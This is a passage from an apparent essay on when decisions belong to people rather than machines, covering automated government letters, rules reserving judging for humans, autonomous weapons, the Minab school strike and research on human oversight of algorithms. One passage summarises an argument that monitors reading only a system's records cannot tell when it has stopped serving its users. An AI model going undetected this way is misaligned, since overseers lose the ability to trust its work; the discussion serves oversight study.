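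Justice Kerr's approach seems better for both of them. It is close to what Bull said about German offices in 1964, because it makes the agency answer for whatever its system sends out in its name. The majority thought such mix-ups would be rare, but Justice Kerr doubted this. The case doesn't settle how Australian courts would treat a system designed to decide alone, because here an official had started the letter and intended it to say something else.

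Legislation can settle in advance whether a computer's decision counts as the agency's. Justice Kerr cited the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which says that it does, and the British act of 1998 does much the same for benefits. Broader reform has been slower. In 2023 the Royal Commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the federal government consulted on one the following year. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to the Privacy Act will require the organisations it covers to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they leave to computer programs that use personal information. Such a statement would not have helped Mr Pintarich, who needed a rule requiring the office to honour its letters.

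### Rules for courts

France was early to reserve decisions for judges. Under its 1978 data protection law, no court decision involving an assessment of human behaviour could be based on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. A judge could not use such a profile even as one consideration among others, whereas administrators and companies could use one as long as it was not the sole basis for their decision.

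The drafters opened the law by declaring that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. This suggests that they based the rule on respect for the person, a concern that would apply to accurate profiles as much as to inaccurate ones. The current version of the rule covers processing intended to evaluate aspects of someone's personality. It would probably cover a score like the one that outperformed New York's bail judges, but it would not cover a program that calculates maintenance payments from two salaries.

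A recital in the EU's AI Act of 2024 says that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that the final decision must remain a "human-driven activity". Recitals explain a law but are not binding. The Act's binding provisions are milder, classifying systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, which means they must be tested, documented and overseen by humans. The recital justifies this classification by the risk of bias, error and opacity, which are all faults in how a system performs. It gives no separate reason for keeping the final decision with a human, so it is unclear whether a system without those faults could ever make that decision.

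Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, called in 2025 for people to have access to a human judge as part of the right to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. Independence is a promising ground for requiring human judges because it doesn't depend on whether machines can judge. A government that wants harsher sentences has to pressure hundreds of judges, some of whom will refuse. If one model decided every case, whoever controlled its training could change all the sentences at once. A critic might answer that several models under separate control would reduce this danger. A critic might also point out that appeal courts already steer large numbers of judges, but those courts do so in public and give reasons.

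In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala in India issued a policy on AI for its district courts. Judges may use approved AI tools for some tasks under supervision, but not to arrive at findings or judgments. The stated reason is that the judge is entirely responsible for the content of a judgment. A judge therefore could not excuse a wrong finding by blaming the tool. It is less clear why a judge who accepts full responsibility may not use a tool to reach findings, since judges already take responsibility for drafts that their clerks write.

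### Phillips v. Parlade

A litigant in Nevada accused a state judge of doing what the Kerala policy forbids. He sued her in federal court, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling in his case, "without any discretionary human thought". American judges are normally immune from such suits, even if they acted maliciously or exceeded their authority. The litigant argued that the immunity did not apply because a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act.

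In August 2026 Judge Gloria Navarro dismissed the case. Her ruling, which the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes on his blog at Reason, relies on an established test for whether an act is judicial. Two of the test's factors are whether the act is a normal function of a judge and whether the dispute centres on a case before that judge. Issuing a ruling is plainly such a function. The litigant also cited no authority for the claim that relying on AI had left the judge without any jurisdiction.

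Judge Navarro was deciding whether the claim could proceed, so she considered what would follow if the allegation were true, without finding that the state judge had used AI. She also did not hold that judges may let AI write their rulings. Volokh notes that the litigant could still raise his objection on appeal in the state courts, or in disciplinary proceedings against the judge.

The ruling and *Pintarich* addressed different questions, though their results look opposed. *Pintarich* held that a letter was not a decision because no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. The Nevada case concerned immunity, and the court treated a ruling as a judicial act even on the assumption that no human had thought about it. Immunity lets judges decide without fear of being sued by the losing party, and courts would defeat that purpose if they examined how much thought went into each ruling.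 A state appeal court hearing the same allegation could still hold that the parties were owed a human decision and send the case back.

The law deliberately shields judges from one of the main ways of holding people to account, which is a little awkward for anyone who wants human judges because humans can be held to account. Judges must still give reasons, their rulings can be appealed, and they can be disciplined in bad cases. A machine's ruling could also come with reasons and be open to appeal, so only discipline requires a person.

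### The case for AI judges, and against

Volokh has defended the idea of AI judges. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he imagined software that regularly beats human lawyers in brief-writing competitions, and argued that the same technology could write judicial opinions. He argued that we should in principle accept it as a judge if its opinions regularly won competitions against those of human judges and its operators could protect it from hacking, even though the opinions would not stem from human judgement.

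Under Volokh's test, only the written opinion matters. Suppose experienced lawyers read two opinions in Ada's appeal, one by a machine and one by a person, without knowing which is which, and find the machine's more persuasive. Volokh would find it odd to prefer the other merely because a person wrote it. The test can also account for compassion, because the lawyers should find the machine's opinion less persuasive if the case called for compassion and the opinion had none.

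Persuasiveness is an imperfect guide to being right. A good advocate can write a winning brief for either side, and at most one side ought to win. The judges of the competition would have to spot well-written mistakes, which might get harder as the writing improved. Giving them cases with an agreed legal answer, like GPT-5's car accident case, would help, but hard cases seldom have such an answer.

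Some legal scholars reject the test itself. They argue that a text becomes a judicial opinion partly through the way the judge arrived at it, and that a machine can produce the text without doing the judge's work. A judge has to establish the facts, which includes questioning witnesses and noticing how they behave, then apply the law to those facts and justify the result to the people it binds. These scholars argue that machines fail at all three tasks because they do not understand language or people, and that improving them will not help because they differ from human judges in kind.

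The objection about witnesses is the most concrete. A written competition would never reveal that a judge had believed a liar. But many appeals, including most of those consisting of legal argument, involve no witnesses, and New York's bail judges did not seem to benefit from seeing defendants in person. The claim that machines do not understand language depends on the unsettled arguments about Searle's Chinese room. The point about justification is harder to dismiss, though by Posner's account judges' published reasons may not be why they decided as they did either.

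These scholars also say that accepting AI judges would require us to rethink what law is in a democracy. That concedes more than they may intend, because if machines cannot be judges under democracies' current definition of the role, part of the obstacle is that definition, which a democracy may change.

Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, made a shorter case against replacing judges with AI in June 2026. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports that he welcomes AI's help with large quantities of documents, especially in complex fraud trials. But he holds that it lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings", and that impressions and emotional responses are an important part of judging. That objection is about what machines are, but he also says that people will not accept an unwelcome decision from a machine as readily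 as from a human being.

Judicial experience gives Lord Sumption's first point some weight, but judges' emotional responses don't always serve justice. In Posner and Saran's experiment, the judges' sympathies influenced their decisions where legally they should not have. Lord Sumption would presumably say that a good judge can tell which feelings to trust, in which case that ability is the important quality.

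Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested the second point in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In their experiments, ordinary people did regard proceedings before a human judge as fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing or when its decisions were easier to interpret. It also seemed to come more from doubts about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that the AI had failed to treat anyone with dignity. If so, public acceptance depends partly on how well the AI performs, and it could grow. But the participants were judging imaginary cases, and somebody who has just lost custody of a child may feel differently.

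### Weapons and "appropriate" judgement

Negotiators have included the word "judgement" in the proposed rule on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) identifies "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as the central requirement both in these talks and in REAIM, a parallel series of international meetings on military AI.

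The phrase reserves a role for humans, but the word "appropriate" leaves open how large that role must be. It may be enough for an officer to switch on a ship's anti-missile gun far out at sea, while in a town a person may have to approve each target. Diplomats from countries that disagree about nearly everything else can all accept the word, which makes it useful for reaching agreement but weak as a requirement.

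The United States has had a similar formula since 2012. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that this does not require manual control, and that a commander who decides when, where and why to use a weapon may have exercised enough judgement even if the weapon selects the particular target. The directive requires senior officials to review certain new weapons, but it does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

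Its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, so its case for human judgement rests mainly on how well the weapons perform. It also restates the duty of those who authorise or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and under the law of war, which is a matter of accountability. It does not rely on the papal encyclical's idea that a machine by its nature may not take a life.

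Davidovic argues that agents built on language models could meet the letter of such formulas while leaving people nothing to judge. Armies want these agents for combining information from drones, radar, intercepted messages and patrol reports. Older software displayed such data according to rules fixed in advance. An agent can take a plain instruction, decide which sensors to use, weigh conflicting reports and describe what is going on.

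In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander suspects that a truck in a convoy is carrying a hostage and asks the agent to identify it. The agent might notice that three cameras picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothing, and name a truck. Suppose the commander then orders an attack on the others. A human has judged whether to use force, as the formulas require. But the agent decided what the blue meant, and a different interpretation would have changed the commander's decision. Davidovic concludes that some uses of these agents are incompatible with the requirement of human judgement, although she thinks a ban on them is unrealistic.

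Commanders have always depended on other people's interpretations, and an intelligence officer who named the wrong truck would mislead them as badly as an agent would. Both can be questioned, but only the officer can face an inquiry afterwards. Davidovic's complaint is therefore partly about responsibility. It is also that the proposed rules place human judgement at the moment of deploying the weapon, after much of the work that calls for judgement is over.

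Campaigners want binding rules rather than a formula. Before the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) joined Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots in asking governments for a one-year mandate to negotiate such rules. They appealed to human dignity and feared indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability. Better weapons might avoid the attacks and the bias, but they would not prevent the erosion of accountability.

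Anews reports that the conference gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. It gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, though the UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026 and 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the International Committee of the Red Cross called the agreement a missed opportunity.

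The Red Cross wants the eventual instrument to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects are unpredictable and those that directly target people. Engineers could avoid the first prohibition by making a weapon more predictable, but the second would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Governments that resist the second prohibition will want a justification for that.

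## Ways to divide decisions between people and machines

A ban on weapons that target people would reserve a class of decisions for humans, and legislatures could do the same for benefit sanctions. If Parliament reserved good-reason decisions, an official would decide Ada's case from scratch. Parliament could instead let a computer recommend a sanction before an official opened her file. It could let the computer cut her payment and have an official review the decision only if she asked. Or it could let the computer decide alone once it had met a performance standard.

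### Reserving whole classes of decision

This policy suits people who think that the gap is ontological and that claimants are owed a human decision, since no test result could then change their answer. It also suits people who care mainly about responsibility, such as the defenders of the Non-Delegable Core. People who value judgement because it produces right decisions have more reason to hesitate. If the bail simulation was right, leaving New York's release decisions to judges kept many people in jail whom a model would have released without more missed court dates.

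Officials can also delegate a decision reserved for people without anyone noticing. An official who pastes Ada's file into a chatbot and signs the answer has delegated her case, even if the statute requires a person to decide it. Nobody knows how common this is because, as *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes, most studies measure people's willingness to use AI or their own reports of using it.

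The legislature also has to say which decisions are reserved for people, but a case can look routine until someone notices what is unusual about it. Ada's file might begin like thousands of others, with one line recording a missed interview, and her case becomes difficult only when somebody reads the note about the electricity.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) describe a military version of the problem. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, while a person looking at the same man sees that he is bathing or enjoying the sun, and wonders whether to shoot. They argue that something important can make people stop even when they are not looking for it. They doubt that machines can do this, partly because engineers would probably have programmed the ability already if it could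 be codified. This repeats the mistake in the codifiability argument, because a system can learn things that nobody has written down. But only testing would show whether a system detects unusual details as reliably as a good soldier does.

If officials sort the files into routine and difficult, they have to read all of them, which uses up most of the time saved. If a machine sorts them, it makes the decision that needs judgement in every case it calls routine. Random checks would catch few of its mistakes. Suppose 50 files in every batch of 1,000 contain something unusual and the machine spots 40 of them. An auditor who rereads 5 per cent of the files it called routine will find, on average, one of the twenty cases missed in every two batches. Over a year the department would learn how often the sorting fails, but most of the people whose cases were missed would stay sanctioned.

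*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting work into five tiers. It grades each stage of a task by how easily someone can check the output, how far errors spread and whether anyone can undo them, how contested the goal is, and how much someone must answer for the result. Checking proofs needs the least human involvement while the system runs, and judicial decisions are among the tasks that need a human signature. The scheme is useful for planning, but it grades kinds of work, so Ada and Jeremy would fall in the same tier. It also calls for a human signature where the rules already require an answerable person, so it doesn't help a legislature decide whether to make such a rule.

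### Machines that recommend and people who decide

According to a more modest version of the argument from judgement, machines may inform a decision, but a person must make the final judgement. Many governments have adopted this policy because it seems to combine the machine's consistency with the official's ability to spot exceptions.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and related documents and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. People defer to automated advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it. Police in London who oversaw a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they really were. Explaining the advice can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Green mentions an exception, a child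 welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Green also finds a contradiction in a ruling by Wisconsin's supreme court, which let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But if a score may never change a sentence, it can't improve sentencing, and judges have no reason to consult it.

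When people override an algorithm, they can easily make things worse. If officials override it in 100 yes-or-no decisions and it would have been right in 60 of them, the number of correct decisions falls from 60 to 40, because reversing the algorithm's answer makes every right answer wrong and every wrong answer right. In general, if the algorithm would have been right in a share *a* of the overridden cases, overriding changes the number of correct decisions per 100 by 100 × (1 − 2*a*), which is a loss whenever *a* is above one half.

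An official is worth having even if she is no more accurate than the algorithm overall, as long as she can pick out cases it usually gets wrong, such as Meehl's professor with the broken leg.

The sum also counts all mistakes as equal. If the officials overrode the algorithm only to excuse people, they may still have done more good than harm, since a wrongful sanction can be much worse than a wrongful excuse.

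So a study of overrides has to separate officials who predict badly from officials who are more lenient. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for bail judges in a large American city. They compared each judge with the algorithm, set to release the same share of defendants as the judge did. A judge who overrode it purely out of leniency would do as well as the algorithm. If she was worse at predicting, more of the people she released would miss court or be arrested again than if the algorithm had chosen whom to release.

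According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the study, the judges rejected 12 per cent of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of those to detain high-risk ones. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

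The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues think they did so by using facts it did not have. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

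The better judges seem to have used judgement in the basic sense, since they noticed things that mattered in a case and that the formula left out. But if every judge may override the formula, nine will use that power badly for each one who uses it well. A court could restrict overrides to judges with good records, because it eventually learns which defendants came back. The benefits department has no such record for good-reason decisions. The law also required these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the study cannot show how well officials override when they may also weigh hardship.

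Recommendations can change what people do without giving them new information. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30 to 40 per cent more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that the risk predictions had not changed. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation will get less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Judges in other courts cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025).

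Having a human make the decision may not keep responsibility clear. The judges in Albright's study seem to have felt that the algorithm shared the blame. Green worries that blame will fall on junior staff instead, and cites a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he and the vendors had chosen to use a system that he admitted was usually wrong.

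Li and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. A department that would otherwise rely on officials alone could take this as a reason to give them AI. But if the machine is already better than the officials, adding them will probably reduce accuracy, so the department needs another reason to involve them.

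### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the town of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed at least 175 people, most of them children, while a UN mission later put the number at 157. The American military was using Maven, a system made by Palantir that combines intelligence and helps staff choose and rank targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

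The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of the causes come mostly from unnamed officials. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported preliminary findings that officers had used outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. A fence had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The officials thought human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

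In July, CNN's sources said that commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the platform for developing targets had built-in alerts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays their account.

Bloomberg's sources put more of the blame on reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports them as saying that some staff had expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, also citing Bloomberg, adds that Maven helped cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and that nobody from the teams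 responsible for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN's sources say people dismissed warnings, while Bloomberg's say people expected a warning that never came. These accounts could both be right if the alerts were in the military's databases and the staff were relying on Maven. It is still unclear who approved this target, what that person saw on the screen, and how much Maven contributed to the choice. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports only that the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision.

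If the reports are broadly right, the target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who were all capable of judgement but had too little time and were confident of something false. By Cooper's account, a human already made the final decision, so requiring this would have changed nothing.

The "anchor" in Li and colleagues' title helps explain why more reviewers might not have helped either. An anchor is a point at which trusted information or a human decision enters an automated process from outside. Suppose a system leaves exactly the same record in two situations, but is still doing what its users want in only one of them. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same answer both times, so it will be wrong once. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Their example is a reference in a scientific paper, which can look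 complete whether or not the cited work exists, so someone has to search the literature to find out.

The same reasoning applies to people. An entry reading "military facility" looked the same after the building became a school, so a reviewer could discover the mistake only by checking another source, such as recent satellite images. Software could also do that check. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services like Google Maps and pass anomalies to people. After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven tools for finding inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. A machine that flags possible errors in targets seems more useful to a hurried commander than one that only supplies more targets, provided the commander has time to act on the warnings.

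### Human review on request

Some people, including Susienka, believe that claimants are owed a human decision but may waive it. Letting a machine decide unless a claimant asks for a person partly satisfies this view. It also saves far more time than having an official approve every decision, because most people never ask.

Green objects that this policy leaves people to seek help after the decision has harmed them. Many will not know that they can seek help, or will lack the means to do so, and a remedy may take months. Ada would have to make another telephone call after spending the day ringing the electricity supplier. Green also expects reviewers to override algorithms as badly as other officials do.

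That last objection may be too pessimistic. Much of Green's evidence concerns people who look at an algorithm's output and try to guess when it is wrong. A claimant who asks for a review often brings a fact the computer never had. Ada, for example, could send in her disconnection letter. Reviewers in Minab lacked this kind of outside information. The policy works worst for people who don't realise which of their circumstances matter, or who are too ill or frightened to write.

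A department could let the machine decide only in a claimant's favour. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for humanitarian aid, in which a system may order households in a queue for human review but may not reject anyone. In the benefits case, a computer could excuse Ada by itself but would have to send every proposed sanction to an official. Officials would still be checking recommendations, with all the weaknesses people have at that task, but at least a claimant would not have to complain before anyone read her file.

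The protection is weaker when money runs out. If an aid agency can afford to help 100 households, a family that is 900th in the queue gets nothing, even though the system has not rejected it. Nowak wants people to set the priorities that determine the order, and in such a case this matters more than who signs the refusal.

### Delegating once a system meets a standard

Someone who values judgement only because it leads to right decisions, and who thinks the gap between human and machine judgement could close, should be willing to delegate once a machine decides well enough. This policy gives more weight to evidence than the others do. Its weakness is that a department can't test a machine's decisions unless it already knows the right answers.

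Nowak built a model to learn how people think aid should be shared out. Real people's preferences offer no known correct answers to check the model against, so Nowak invented a population with fixed moral preferences and tested whether the model could recover them. It passed all sixteen checks. This shows that the model can learn the kind of preferences Nowak specified, but it cannot show that those preferences are good. Nowak has not yet trained the model on real people's answers.

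A system can also pass a fair test and then go out of date. Li and colleagues point out that the right answer can change while the incoming information looks the same. If a town loses its bus service, "I couldn't get there" becomes a better excuse, even though claimants write the same words as before.

For work with many steps, they offer a way to calculate how often to check. Let *p* be the lowest probability that a step is correct when all earlier steps were correct. The chance that *L* steps in a row are all correct is then at least *p* to the power *L*. If a designer wants that chance to be at least τ, the longest stretch between checks is ln τ / ln *p*, rounded down. With τ at 0.5, that gives 13 steps when *p* is 0.95 and 68 when *p* is 0.99, so a department could delegate more as a system improved. They would also put a check before any serious, irreversible step. The formula suits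 an agent that updates records and sends letters, where someone can tell whether a step was correct, but it gives little help in judging whether Ada had a good reason.

Green would move human control to an earlier stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and win public approval. This gives people a say over whether to delegate, which is a more effective form of control than letting a tired official override the algorithm. But nobody considers Ada's case at that stage, so the proposal would not satisfy someone who thinks she is owed individual attention.

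Li and colleagues also place the permanent human role above the level of individual cases. They argue that machines may take over checking and routine decisions, but that people or institutions must keep the authority to set and revise a system's goals. This is close to Moor's one exception and sounds right, but their point about records does not establish it. People have the same trouble with ambiguous records, and a sensor or a database can sometimes supply what is missing. The conclusion rests on their decision to consider only AI that serves human purposes, which makes it nearly true by definition that humans must choose those purposes. They leave it to society to judge whether the people in charge have chosen legitimate purposes.

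### Staying in practice

Every policy that gives machines some of the work may erode the skills of the people who do the rest. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Machines take the ordinary cases, so operators get less practice but still have to handle the hardest exceptions. An official who had decided only ten cases in a year might be poorly prepared to decide Ada's.

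Wood and Rebera answer this worry by treating judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up. By default, they would not use an opaque system, meaning one whose users cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In their example, an enemy is mobilising but has not yet attacked, and a commander can manage for now but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front. If neither her colleagues nor simpler software can relieve her, she should consider giving an opaque system some of the work, perhaps only intercepting incoming missiles. They imagine a meter of her remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. If she has delegated anything, the meter should be near 0 by the end of the day. A higher reading would mean she delegated more than she needed to.

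The proposal sensibly keeps commanders in practice, and it recognises that a person who nominally decides everything may be too exhausted to decide anything well. But fatigue is a poor guide to what to delegate. A commander who has no energy left at the end of the day cannot cope with an attack at midnight. She also has to judge how tired she is, which tired people do badly, although Wood and Rebera would have superiors step in when a subordinate can't be trusted to do this. And under the rule, a rested commander could have to keep a task that a machine would do with fewer deaths. Wood and Rebera do allow for using an opaque system that clearly improves outcomes, but then the choice to delegate depends on the machine's performance as well as the commander's fatigue.

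*Do Machines Lack Judgement?* concedes that it has no sure way to protect a skill that people always hand over first. The system that frees the most attention should usually be the first one people use, so the skill it replaces will fade.

It is uncertain how serious the loss would be. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say there is almost no research on how repeated delegation to language models affects people's ability to think for themselves. The bail study gives some reason to doubt that practice alone builds judgement, because the judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as those who did worse. Practice probably helps more when people find out which of their decisions were mistaken, and officials who sanction claimants seldom find out unless the claimants appeal.

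The official could write down a provisional decision before seeing the machine's recommendation. This might preserve some of his practice in making decisions and make him less likely to defer to the machine. Green cites experiments in which this improved the results of people working with algorithms. The department could also see where the official and the machine disagree, and those files are the most worth reviewing. But the official would have to read every file properly, so the department would save hardly any of his time.
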